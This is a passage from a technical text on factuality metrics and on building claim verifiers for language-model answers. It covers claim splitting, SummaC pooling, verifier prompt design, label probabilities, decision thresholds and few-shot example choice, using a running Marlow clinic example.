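If an answer contains *n* claims and the context supports *s* of them, the usual score is

share supported = *s* / *n*

The longer Marlow answer scores 3/4, or 75%. A model's FActScore is the average of this share over its answers, excluding those where it declined to respond. Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind it: nobody can reasonably dispute whether a fact has support, all facts matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. The second assumption is doubtful when the answer is to a particular question. Someone who wants to know when to visit the clinic cares about the weekdays and hardly at all about 2009.

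A model can also raise its share of supported claims by writing less. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) measures this share with a FActScore-style pipeline that uses MiniCheck, a small entailment model, as the verifier. After one form of fine-tuning, the share of supported claims in Mistral-7B's biographies rose from 29.6% to 76.6%. But the average number of claims per biography fell from 63 to about 10, so the number of supported claims fell from roughly 19 to 8. Refusals rose from 1% to 29%. The paper reports the share, the claim count and the refusal rate together, which is good practice.

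VeriScore deals with length by adding a recall term:

*P* = *s* / *n*, *R* = min(*s* / *K*, 1), F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*K* is the median number of claims that models make in answers of the same kind. If *K* were 6, the Marlow answer would have *P* = 0.75, *R* = 0.5 and a score of 0.6. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses this measure, computed with GPT-5. The measure is meant for comparing models and can mislead about a single answer. Song and colleagues found that, on questions that need only short replies, GPT-4o scored below Claude 3 Haiku even though slightly more of its claims had support (74.7% against 72.7%). GPT-4o made an average of 3.4 claims per answer, and *K* was 4.

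### The strict rule and how errors compound

The strict rule passes an answer only if every claim passes, that is, if *s* = *n*. It suits a system that must not hand on a single invented date. But it also compounds the verifier's own mistakes. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, all of them supported, and the verifier wrongly rejects each with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The chance that the answer fails is

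1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If one rejected claim fails the whole answer and errors are independent, a verifier that accepts 95% of supported claims would fail about 64% of fully supported answers with 20 claims. ChatGPT's biographies in the FActScore study averaged 35 facts, and at that length the verifier would fail 83%. To fail only 5% of fully supported 20-claim answers, it could wrongly reject only about one claim in 390.

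A failure under this rule is also weak evidence that something is wrong with the answer. Suppose a second answer has 19 supported claims and one invented one, and the verifier catches an invented claim 80% of the time. This answer fails with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.95¹⁹, or 92%, compared with 64% for the first answer, so a failure does little to distinguish the two.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a verifier that misreads one sentence of the context will probably misjudge every claim that rests on it. This concentrates the errors in fewer answers, so fewer than 64% would fail. A designer could also accept answers with one rejected claim. If errors were independent, this would lower the failure rate to 26%, but it would also let the Marlow answer pass with its invented date.

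When parts of a sentence remain uncertain, *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) rewrites them as fuller claims, runs a new search and judges them again. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this second check raised the share of unsupported sentences caught from 16% to 52%. It also raised false rejections of supported sentences from about 5% to 11%, so it would make the compounding of false rejections worse. Listing the rejected claims for a person to look at is more useful than giving only a pass or fail.

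### Pooling scores with SummaC

Entailment models produce probabilities, which a pipeline can combine without first turning them into verdicts. SummaC splits both the document and the summary into sentences and tests every pair. For the summary mentioned earlier, the entailment scores were:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
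| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC takes the highest score in each column, treating the document sentence with that score as the evidence, and averages these scores: (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67. This average works like the share of supported claims. Using the minimum score of 0.04 instead would correspond to the strict rule.

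Using the highest score is riskier with a long document because each extra sentence is another chance for a fluke. Suppose an entailment model gives an unsupported claim a high score against one irrelevant sentence in 100, independently. In a document of 33 sentences, the average in one of SummaC's test sets, at least one fluke would occur 28% of the time. Laban and colleagues built a second version, less sensitive to such flukes, that counts how many scores in a column fall into each of 50 bands and learns how much weight to give each band. Average balanced accuracy over six datasets rose from 72.1% to 74.4%.

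They recommend testing sentence against sentence, but their results support this more clearly for weak models than for strong ones. With an entailment model trained only on MNLI, the simpler version scored 56.4% on whole texts and 70.3% on sentence pairs. With a model also trained on a second dataset, it scored 72.1% both ways, and it did best, at 73.1%, when testing one summary sentence at a time against the whole document. Splitting the summary apparently still helped the stronger model a little, but splitting the document was unnecessary.

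### How the choice of splitting changes the score

The share of supported claims depends on how the answer is split. The longer Marlow answer scores 75% when split as in the table. A splitter in VeriScore's style might keep the second sentence as one claim, describing a state and its time, which would lower the score to 2/3, or 67%. Adding "The Marlow clinic is a clinic" to the table's claims would raise the score to 4/5, or 80%.

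Real splitters differ by more than this. Wang and colleagues ran several on the same model responses and found an average of 94 claims per response for SAFE, 34 for VeriScore and 17 for the newer FastFact. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) got 10,686 claims from 200 long GPT-4 responses with VeriScore and 5,198 with RefChecker, which writes each claim as a subject, a relation and an object. Two published scores are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same splitter.

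Their France example shows how the size of a claim affects the penalty for an error. The text says that France is in Europe and that its population in 2026 is 64.5 million, not counting the overseas departments. VeriScore splits this into two claims, so a wrong year would remove half the score. TriQua keeps the population figure as a core fact and attaches the year and the exclusion as separate qualifiers. That makes four units, so a wrong year would remove only a quarter of the score.

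On ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores were closer to human scores than VeriScore's were, with an average error of 0.082 against 0.090. The difference is small, and it exists partly because the human scores also count small facts, which favors methods that count in similar units.

Splitters can also change what an answer says. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes a splitter that alters a claim about the actor Lanny Flaherty so that it gives his date of birth as December 18, 1949. The altered claim passes, and the model gets credit for something it didn't write. Liu and colleagues measured how often splitters change the meaning by asking a language model whether each extracted claim followed from the original text. On the GPT-4 responses, 97.0% of VeriScore's claims did, as did 92.9% of RefChecker's and 98.5% of TriQua's. VeriScore extracted 53 claims per response, so its rate means that one or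 two of them were claims the response didn't make.

Since splitting introduces errors of its own, it is worth asking whether to split at all. Liu and colleagues compared splitting with a few-shot prompt that judged the whole claim at once, on the cleaned benchmark that Seo and colleagues assembled. The table gives F1 scores for two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3.5:

| Method | Larger model | Smaller model |
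|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| TriQua | 85.9 | 83.5 |
| VeriScore | 83.6 | 82.5 |
| RefChecker | 81.1 | 81.5 |

Leaving the claim whole worked best with both models, mainly because the pipelines that split claims rejected a claim if any part failed, and so rejected more supported claims. However, the test favours direct judgement because its claims are short and come with their evidence, so the result doesn't show that one verdict would be enough for a page-long answer. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites earlier findings that splitting does not help consistently across input lengths and verifier strengths. The paper suggests choosing the size of claims by the verifier's confidence, which tracked the verifier's accuracy in its tests and requires no human labels.

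ElementCheck judges simple sentences whole and checks the parts only when a sentence links many entities in a long chain or contains unconnected facts. With GPT-4o-mini, 79% of sentences received a single verdict without being split. On 2,468 sentences that both methods covered, its balanced accuracy for supported and not supported was 73.8%, statistically indistinguishable from VeriScore's 74.4%, with about half as many units to check. The rule for picking complex sentences contributed little, since accuracy stayed within a percentage point when Wang and colleagues chose the same number of sentences by length, by number of entities or at random. The reduction in units seems to come from splitting fewer sentences, regardless of how they are chosen.

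### Claims that lose their meaning when cut out

Some claims cannot be judged outside the answer they came from. Seo and colleagues give the example "This is not considered overpopulation", where "this" is unclear without the preceding sentence. A verifier might reject the claim for that reason, or accept it by taking "this" to be the subject of the passage. They gave a language model only the statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and discarded those it labeled ambiguous or unverifiable, which removed about 42% of the examples. The model may have flagged too many, but even half that rate would be a serious flaw in data meant for testing verifiers.

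Rewriting claims to stand alone helps with pronouns, but a claim without pronouns can also lose its meaning when it is separated from the answer. RefChecker's version of the France example includes the claim that France has a population of 64.5 million. The claim seems complete, but a source that counts the overseas departments would give a higher number and appear to contradict it. ElementCheck reduces this risk by giving the verifier the whole sentence along with the part to judge. Any prompted verifier could be given the whole answer in the same way.

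### Claims that need several passages

If one sentence in the context gives 2009 as the year the Marlow clinic opened and another gives 2021 as the year it stopped admitting overnight patients, the context supports the claim that the clinic stopped admitting them twelve years after it opened. A pipeline that tests this claim against each sentence separately and keeps the highest score will reject it, because neither sentence supports it alone. Laban and colleagues recognised this problem in summaries that fuse several sentences into one. Pairing neighbouring document sentences raised the score of the simpler version of SummaC, used with the MNLI model, from 70.3% to 71.2%, but pairing can't help when the evidence is further apart.

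Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, treat such claims as small proofs. "A paperclip is made of metal" follows from "A paperclip is made of steel" and "Steel is a metal" taken together. Their system scores each premise, scores the step from all the premises to the conclusion, and multiplies the results:

score = score(premise 1) × score(premise 2) × … × score(step)

In their example, the steel premise scores 0.995 and the step scores 0.998. If the other premise also scored 0.995, the claim would score 0.988. The premise scores are the model's estimates of whether each premise is true, so a verifier would need to replace them with scores for whether the context states each premise. Multiplying the scores also lowers the results for long proofs. Ten premises at 0.95 each give a product of 0.60, even before multiplying by the step's score.

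Splitting a claim can cause a false acceptance. Song and colleagues discuss the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A context might support both the victory and the reputation without connecting them. If a splitter reduces the claim to those two facts, both pass and the verifier never checks the connection.

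Keeping the claim whole and giving the verifier all the relevant passages in one prompt is usually safer. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, unsplit claims did best on HoVer, a dataset whose claims require evidence from several documents, and VeriScore's full sentences did better than TriQua's structured facts. When the context is too long for one prompt, the verdict depends on which passages a search finds. A search for "twelve years after it opened" might find neither of the dates needed to check the claim, and the verifier would then reject a claim that the full context supports.

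## Wording the verifier prompt and reading its verdict

Checking a claim against a context requires a prompt that explains the task to the verifier and a rule for turning the reply into a verdict. Both affect which claims pass. Suppose the claim is "Day patients have been seen on weekdays since 2021" and the context is the Marlow text.

### Building the prompt

A verifier prompt can ask a single question. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) gave five small open-weight models a premise, a hypothesis, the question "Does the premise entail the hypothesis?" and an instruction to answer with one word from a list. Without solved examples, macro F1 on MNLI ranged from 0.40 for Llama 3.2 (three billion parameters) to 0.80 for Gemma 2 (nine billion).

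On QNLI, a dataset that pairs questions with sentences that may answer them, Dikaios and colleagues replaced "premise" with "question" and "hypothesis" with "sentence". The resulting question, "Does the question entail the sentence?", makes no sense, but Gemma 2 still scored 0.89. They do report that minor changes in phrasing had a small but measurable effect on results.

The plain question doesn't define "entail", which has a strict meaning in logic and a looser one in computational linguistics. "Decide whether the context supports the claim" is a better task statement for the Marlow example, but the model still has to guess what counts as support.

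The next part of the prompt should limit the evidence to the context. The zero-shot prompt that Seo and colleagues adapted from SAFE has no such rule. In one of their examples, a document lists the phonetic symbol ɲ among the consonants of the Araona language, and the statement says that the language uses the Spanish ñ. o3-mini accepted the statement by drawing on outside knowledge that ɲ stands for the sound of ñ, which, according to Seo and colleagues, the document doesn't supply. The prompt in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) explicitly rules out outside knowledge.

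A related test in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) suggests that this kind of rule can help. The test measured how accurately models confirm factual and false claims. The models did worse on the false ones, apparently because they checked the facts when the task didn't call for it. Telling them not to fact-check raised accuracy on both kinds. A verifier could make a similar mistake when the context is out of date or wrong. The rule should still let the verifier use the ordinary meaning of words, which a total ban on outside knowledge would rule out.

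The choice of labels can undermine this rule. *ODKE+* (Khorshidi, Nikfarjam and colleagues, 2025) describes an Apple system that extracts facts from web pages and has a second language model check each one against its page. The checking prompt asks whether the page contains the fact and allows only the replies "True" and "False". A fact can be true without being supported by the page, so "Supported" is a clearer label than "True".

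The prompt should also say that the whole claim needs support. The *Hybrid Retrieval* prompt, written for scientific claims, emphasizes numbers, units, experimental conditions, comparisons and qualifiers such as "approximately". That is sensible, but a more general instruction to check every part of the claim may help more. Of the 68 errors that Seo and colleagues traced to the verifier, 47% came from missing a fine-grained detail of the statement and only 7% from numbers.

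The context and the claim can come in either order. Seo and colleagues put the document first, whereas *Causal Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the claim first. With the claim first, the model can use the claim while processing the context. With the context first, a system that checks many claims from one answer can process the context once and reuse that computation for each claim.

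Together, these parts give a prompt like the following, which is an illustration and not a tested template:

```
Decide whether the context supports the claim.

Use only the context. You may rely on the ordinary meaning of words,
but not on other facts you know.

The verifier prompt should require the model to check every part of the claim, including dates and qualifiers, and then choose one of three labels. The label is "supported" if a careful reader would infer the whole claim from the context, and "contradicted" if the context rules out at least part of the claim. The label is "not enough information" in all other cases, including when the claim is about something the context does not mention.

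Context: The Marlow clinic opened in 2009. It stopped admitting overnight
patients in 2021. Day patients are still seen from Monday to Friday.

Claim: Day patients have been seen on weekdays since 2021.

Explain your reasoning briefly. Then write the label in square brackets
on the last line.
```

The verdict should be "not enough information", although the word "still" might lead a model to choose "contradicted".

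### How the standard of support changes the verdict

A different claim, "The Marlow clinic saw day patients before 2021," isn't stated outright in the context, but most readers would infer it from the word "still". The claim passes if the prompt defines "supported" as what a careful reader would infer, but fails if the definition requires the context to state the claim explicitly.

In their zero-shot prompt, Seo and colleagues tell the verifier that the document need not support the statement explicitly but should strongly imply it. In their few-shot prompt, they tell it to reject a statement if any information in it is missing from the document. One article in their data reports that the bookmaker Paddy Power deleted an offensive tweet and that a spokesperson said, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant." The statement to be checked was that the company apologised. With the zero-shot prompt,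 o3-mini accepted this on the grounds that the company had "effectively apologized". A verifier following the stricter few-shot prompt could reasonably object that the article contains no apology.

They also ran both prompts on their 159 ambiguous examples, where a change of standard should matter most. GPT-4o accepted 85% of the statements (about 135) with the zero-shot prompt and 62% (about 98) with the few-shot prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 56% (about 89) and 39% (about 62). The few-shot prompt also included nine solved examples, so the drop can't be attributed to the stricter wording alone. Claude accepted fewer statements with the lenient zero-shot prompt than GPT-4o did with the stricter few-shot prompt, so a prompt tuned on one model may be too strict or too lenient for another.

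The right standard depends on the use. A verifier that rejects the claim about day patients before 2021 would annoy a reader who can see the word "still". But for a medicine leaflet, someone might well prefer a verifier that accepts only doses the leaflet states explicitly.

### Two labels or three

Many test sets use two labels, but the pair varies. The fact-verification prompt used by Zhang and colleagues offers only "SUPPORTS" and "REFUTES". Neither fits the claim "The Marlow clinic has forty staff", because the context doesn't mention staff. That is a serious flaw in a prompt for checking answers, since invented details are often about things missing from the context. The labels "supported" and "not supported" avoid this problem because they cover every case.

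A third label is useful when the next step depends on why a claim was rejected. The system can correct the answer if the context contradicts the claim, or it might search for more text if the context neither supports nor contradicts it. The Apple system doesn't need this distinction because it keeps only the facts labeled "True".

Models can confuse the two kinds of rejection, "insufficient" and "refuted". *LLMpedia* (2026), a study that checks encyclopedia articles written by language models, uses a prompt with a rule that a claim the evidence doesn't address is always "insufficient" and never "refuted". "Refuted" requires an explicit statement that conflicts with the claim, such as a founding date of 1920 when the claim gives 1850. The prompt also includes three worked examples. Without this rule, according to the paper, a naive judge treats missing evidence as a refutation, which overstates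 the number of falsehoods in the articles. The confusion does no harm if the pipeline later merges the two labels.

The verdict can also depend on whether a system merges "contradicted" and "not enough information" before or after it picks the most probable label. Suppose a model gives "supported" a probability of 0.45, "contradicted" 0.30 and "not enough information" 0.25. A system that picks the most probable label first would accept the claim, while one that first adds the two negative labels would get 0.55 for "not supported" and reject it.

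### Plain and elaborate prompts

Published prompts differ on most of these choices:

| Prompt | Explicit limit to the context | Standard of support | Labels | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dikaios and colleagues | no | "entail", undefined | two or three | no |
| Khorshidi and colleagues | no | found or grounded in the context | two | no |
| *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* | yes | clear support | three | no |
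| Zhang and colleagues, fact verification | no | undefined | two | yes |
| Seo and colleagues, zero-shot | no | strongly implied | three | yes |
| Seo and colleagues, few-shot | yes | nothing missing | three | yes |

A longer prompt with more guidance does not necessarily work better. *INTEGROUND* (Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) compared three prompts for GPT-4o on hypotheses that need several pieces of evidence. The plain prompt instructs the model to classify the hypothesis "based solely on a set of evidence". The structured prompt has it check the evidence for relevance, completeness and redundancy. The step-by-step prompt has it work out what information the hypothesis requires, what the evidence provides and what is missing. The table shows how often GPT-4o accepted hypotheses with complete evidence and rejected those with part of the evidence removed.

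| Dataset | Plain: accepted / rejected | Structured: accepted / rejected | Step by step: accepted / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank (science facts) | 97.4% / 34.4% | 88.2% / 62.9% | 88.8% / 57.4% |
| WiCE (Wikipedia claims) | 68.4% / 85.3% | 49.8% / 96.8% | 53.0% / 90.9% |
| HotpotQA | 82.2% / 74.8% | 79.4% / 87.4% | 78.4% / 79.6% |
| MuSiQue | 48.0% / 84.2% | 44.6% / 90.8% | 51.4% / 88.0% |

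The longer prompts mostly made GPT-4o stricter without making it better at distinguishing supported from unsupported hypotheses. They caught more incomplete evidence on every dataset, but they usually rejected more supported hypotheses too. The structured prompt raised F1 for the "entailment" label from 76.9 to 81.4 on EntailmentBank, where the plain prompt was too lenient, but lowered it from 75.4 to 63.5 on WiCE, where the plain prompt was already too strict. Cheng and colleagues also tested evidence sets with irrelevant additions and sets that lacked the needed information altogether. Averaged over all four conditions and all four datasets, accuracy was 76% for the plain prompt, 77% for the structured one and 76% for the step-by-step one.

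The comparison has some weaknesses. Only the plain prompt contains the word "solely", so the prompts differ in more than length. Some of the "incomplete" evidence is also arguably sufficient. For example, one EntailmentBank hypothesis says that the northern hemisphere will have the most sunlight in summer, and its evidence includes the statement that a hemisphere of the earth is a kind of place. The dataset counts the evidence as incomplete without that statement, but few readers would think it necessary. Some of the plain prompt's poor score on EntailmentBank probably reflects this stricter standard.

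Dikaios and colleagues argue more strongly for simplicity, reporting that their short prompts matched or beat more elaborate methods, but their evidence is thin. They compare their 72% accuracy for Mistral 7B on MNLI with 67% and 63% from other papers, but the 67% is for a version of the model without instruction tuning, and the papers also chose their solved examples differently. Both studies suggest that each extra instruction needs testing on the claims the verifier will see.

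A test of prompt wording should change one thing at a time. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a good design in which four prompts share the same claim, evidence, labels and output format and differ in only one instruction. In one version, the instruction is to focus on evidence that could support the claim. A verifier's prompt should avoid such one-sided wording unless its author wants to shift the verdicts.

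### Where the evidence sits

A verifier may have to find one relevant sentence in a context of many pages. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested how much the sentence's position matters. They took claims from three datasets and placed the evidence for each at one of eleven evenly spaced points in a longer text, from beginning to end. The filler came from the Wikipedia article on llamas, and the total length ranged from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

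Accuracy was generally higher when the evidence was near the beginning or end of the text than when it was in the middle. It also tended to fall as the text grew longer. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four lengths on one dataset, FEVEROUS. With the evidence alone, each of these models scored 82%.

| Model | Evidence at the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69–75% | 52–63% | 67–76% |
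| Llama-3.1-70B | 83–84% | 71–83% | 79–82% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80–84% | 76–83% | 70–81% |

When the evidence was in the middle of the longest text, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 52%, close to guessing and lower than the 62% it scored when given only the claim. The larger models lost much less, and Qwen3-32B did worst with the evidence at the end. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of all of these and may handle a text of this length easily. However, real contexts contain passages on the same subject as the claim, which are harder to ignore than an unrelated article about llamas.

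One remedy is to give the verifier less text. The *Hybrid Retrieval* pipeline supplies only the five evidence sentences that its search ranks highest. This avoids a prompt with a long middle, but cropping can also remove a sentence that would change the verdict. When the whole context fits in the prompt, it is safer to keep all of it and repeat the most relevant passages at the end, just before the claim.

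### Reading the verdict from the reply

A program usually has to extract the label from the model's reply. Searching for the word "supported" is unreliable because it also matches "not supported". Zhang and colleagues take the text after "answer is", which works only if the model uses that phrase. Seo and colleagues have the model put its label in square brackets, so a program can tell "[Attributable]" from "[Not Attributable]".

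Several recent prompts require JSON, a format with named fields that programs can read. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, the reply contains a label and the numbers of the evidence sentences that support it. This makes errors easier to find because a person can check the cited sentences without reading the whole context. A reply counted as valid in that paper if it contained a JSON object with a usable label.

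Models don't always follow the format. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), which compares models as fact-checkers in several languages, started with one prompt and adjusted it by hand until each model's replies matched the expected labels. The prompt needed no changes for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The version for Mixtral 8x7B spelled out the format, with "1. True" as an example, and specified labels in English. Adjusting the prompts was reasonable, but differences between the models' scores may partly reflect differences between their prompts.

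A pipeline also needs a rule for replies it still can't parse. It can run the verifier again and, if that fails, treat the claim as not supported, which is the cautious choice when false acceptances are worse than false rejections. Dropping these claims from a test can inflate the verifier's measured accuracy, because a model is probably more likely to ramble or hedge on a hard claim than on an easy one. Test results should therefore include the number of unparseable replies alongside the accuracy.

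### Reading the verdict from label probabilities

Dikaios and colleagues avoid unreadable replies by never generating one. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a program can look up how probable each permitted label is as a continuation of the prompt. A label may consist of several tokens. If *x* is the prompt and *y* is a label with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, its score is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities:

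*L*(*y* | *x*) = log *P*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *P*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + …

They then rescale the scores so that the probabilities of the permitted labels add up to 1:

*P*(*y* | *x*) = exp *L*(*y* | *x*) / Σ exp *L*(*y*′ | *x*)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the permitted labels *y*′, and the label with the highest probability becomes the verdict.

Suppose a verifier that answers "supported" or "not supported" checks the claim that the Marlow clinic saw day patients before 2021. It gives "supported" a probability of 0.60 as the next token. It gives "not" a probability of 0.30 and, after "not", gives "supported" 0.95, so the label "not supported" has a probability of 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285. The two labels add up to 0.885, and the rest goes to other outputs, such as answers that begin with "The". After rescaling so that the two labels sum to 1, the probability of "supported" is 0.60/0.885,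 or about 0.68.

Rescaling can hide how little probability the model gave to either label. If the two labels had probabilities of only 0.060 and 0.0285, the result would still be 0.68, although the model would almost certainly have written something else. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats the model as having abstained when most of the probability falls outside the permitted answers.

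The wording of the labels matters too. The rescaling only makes the probabilities add up to 1, although Dikaios and colleagues present it as a way to make labels of different lengths comparable. Each extra token can still lower a label's probability. The reduction is small when the later tokens are nearly certain, as in the Marlow example. For QNLI, however, one of their labels was "Not Entailment", while the prompt called for exactly one word. A model that followed this instruction would give that label too little probability. Using single letters or numbers as labels avoids both problems.

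The method also requires access to the probabilities, which, as Zhang and colleagues note, the providers of closed models often don't offer.

### Choosing a threshold

With a probability, a system doesn't have to accept every claim for which "supported" is the most likely label. It can take into account how much each kind of error costs. Let *p* be the probability that the context supports the claim, *c*_FA the cost of a false acceptance and *c*_FR the cost of a false rejection. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*_FA, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *p* × *c*_FR. Accepting is at least as good when

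*p* ≥ *c*_FA / (*c*_FA + *c*_FR)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the claim about day patients before 2021 passes with its score of 0.68. If a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, and the claim fails.

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that the context supports about 90% of the claims the verifier scores at 0.9, and likewise for other values. Suppose it supports only 70% of them. If the loss is 9 for accepting an unsupported claim and 1 for rejecting a supported one, accepting a claim scored at 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, compared with 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for rejecting it, so the rule would lead to the worse choice.

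An untested verifier's probabilities may not be calibrated. Dikaios and colleagues did not test this directly, but they compared how often models chose each label with how often that label was correct. With no solved examples, Phi-4-mini's share of "entails" verdicts on SciTail, a set of science questions turned into entailment pairs, was 36 percentage points away from the true share. Llama 3.1 was 24 points off on QNLI, and Gemma 2 was almost exactly right on MNLI. A large gap is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the probabilities are wrong, since even a calibrated model can overuse the more common label when it is unsure.

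Scores can be useful without being calibrated. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, discussed earlier, found that a verifier's confidence tracked its accuracy, so verdicts with higher scores tend to be more reliable. Someone with a few hundred labelled claims can therefore skip the formula, try a range of thresholds, weight the errors at each one by how serious they are, and keep the threshold with the lowest total. They should repeat this after any change to the prompt, because Cheng and colleagues' results show that new wording can make a verifier much stricter even when its overall accuracy barely moves.

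### Reasoning before the verdict

The illustrative Marlow prompt asks for an explanation before the label because a model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the label can't influence it. The same applies to JSON output, where the reasoning field should come before the label field.

The evidence that reasoning improves a verifier's accuracy is mixed. Seo and colleagues trained a small verifier to give its verdict either directly or after reasoning, and its macro F1 was 83.8 in both cases. With a different base model, reasoning lowered the score from 82.8 to 81.9. In the GPT-4o test, the step-by-step prompt made little difference to average accuracy.

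Zhang and colleagues found that written reasoning had larger effects in older models. They gave GPT-3.5 solved examples with and without reasoning. On ordinary entailment pairs from MNLI, accuracy was 74% either way. On pairs that a program had altered, for instance by swapping a number or replacing a word with its opposite, reasoning raised accuracy from 31% to 52%. On fact verification, the gain was about one point on the original data and seven points on a version built to defeat shortcuts, in which the claim and its evidence both state the contrary fact. Reasoning seems to have helped most when a superficial comparison of words would give the wrong answer.

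Many current models reason before replying even when the prompt doesn't ask them to, so the instruction matters mainly for small models and for systems that must check huge numbers of claims with little compute. The Apple system, which handles 150,000 to 250,000 new facts a day, uses a one-word verdict. Seo and colleagues also argue for reasoning because a person can read it and spot a mistake, which is a good reason to ask for it when someone will review the rejected claims.

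Reasoning makes label probabilities harder to use. Once a model has written "the context gives no starting date", it will give "not supported" a probability close to 1, even if it might have reasoned differently on another run. Running the verifier several times with some randomness and counting the verdicts gives a better measure. Zhang and colleagues sampled 40 lines of reasoning per item and took the majority answer, which raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the altered fact-verification data from 76.2% to 78.6%. If 36 of 40 runs end in "supported", the share of 0.9 can serve as the probability in the threshold rule. This share needs the same check against labelled claims, because a model that misreads the context the same way on every run will give the same wrong verdict each time.

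## Choosing the examples for a few-shot verifier

A prompt can tell a verifier to accept whatever a careful reader would infer, but careful readers may disagree about the claim "The Marlow clinic saw day patients before 2021", which depends on the word "still" in the context. A solved example can settle such a case. Suppose the prompt contains the context "The museum still opens on Mondays after its repairs", the claim "The museum opened on Mondays before its repairs" and the verdict "supported". A model that follows this example should accept the Marlow claim. Changing the verdict to "not supported" would set a stricter standard.

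Seo and colleagues suspect that examples help because fact verification has too many edge cases for one instruction to cover. Definitions are still useful. In *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, Bezerra and Amancio (2026) had open-weight models classify why one scientific paper cites another. Keeping the same three solved examples but adding a definition and an illustrative sentence for each label raised macro F1 on one dataset by 0.095 for one model and 0.028 for the other.

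Examples also convey things their author may not have intended, such as how common each label is and how long the reasoning should be. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) describes earlier research which found that the mix of labels among the examples affected a model's output more than whether those labels were correct.

### An experiment with nine examples

Seo and colleagues took their examples from ANLI, a dataset of entailment pairs that people wrote to make models misclassify them, and from their own synthetic dataset of statements that need evidence from several documents. For the synthetic dataset, they had a language model pick a fact from a Wikipedia article, write a question about it and answer the question from another article. After several rounds, the model combined the facts into one statement. To make unsupported statements, they removed some of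 the documents or changed a detail.

Seo and colleagues sampled three examples for each of the labels "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory". Language models drafted the reasoning for each example, and the researchers checked and refined it. All 12 language models tested received the same nine examples, and all but one scored higher with them than with the zero-shot prompt. The best, o1, rose from 85.4 to 88.7. The table shows macro F1 for the four models that they also tested with four other sets of examples. These scores come from the version of their benchmark with corrected labels and no ambiguous statements.

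| Model | Zero-shot | Nine examples | Range over four other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 | 86.4–87.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0 | 86.0 | 85.3–85.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.2 | 83.9 | 83.5–84.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 73.9 | 73.4–75.1 |

The particular examples evidently mattered little. But Seo and colleagues made all five sets in the same way, so the narrow ranges don't show what would happen with a different mix of labels or carelessly written reasoning.

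The gains also varied by type of claim. The next table gives macro F1 without and with examples on three parts of the benchmark: eleven datasets from the LLM-AggreFact collection, HoVer's multi-document claims, and CoverBench, which includes financial tables and JSON data.

| Model | LLM-AggreFact | HoVer | CoverBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.0 → 89.5 | 78.2 → 85.4 | 77.7 → 78.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.7 → 76.1 | 67.8 → 70.7 | 60.1 → 63.7 |
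| o1 | 85.4 → 90.9 | 84.6 → 87.9 | 81.9 → 78.5 |
| o3-mini | 88.0 → 88.7 | 83.1 → 86.1 | 84.1 → 80.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.1 → 86.2 | 82.9 → 83.1 | 79.4 → 79.8 |

GPT-4o's large gain on HoVer may come partly from the synthetic examples, which combine several documents, as HoVer does. On CoverBench, o1 and o3-mini each lost about three and a half points. Seo and colleagues say a few examples can't cover such varied formats, which would explain a small gain but not a loss. Both models reason before replying without being told to, and the few-shot prompt makes them mark each step as extraction, inference or conclusion. That format may have interfered with working through a table, although the experiment didn't test this.

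On SciFact, the remaining part, GPT-4o lost about four points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about eight. SciFact contributes only 89 scientific claims, so four points is three or four claims.

### Did the examples improve judgement or only raise the standard?

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the examples because, as described earlier, the few-shot prompt also had stricter instructions than the zero-shot one.

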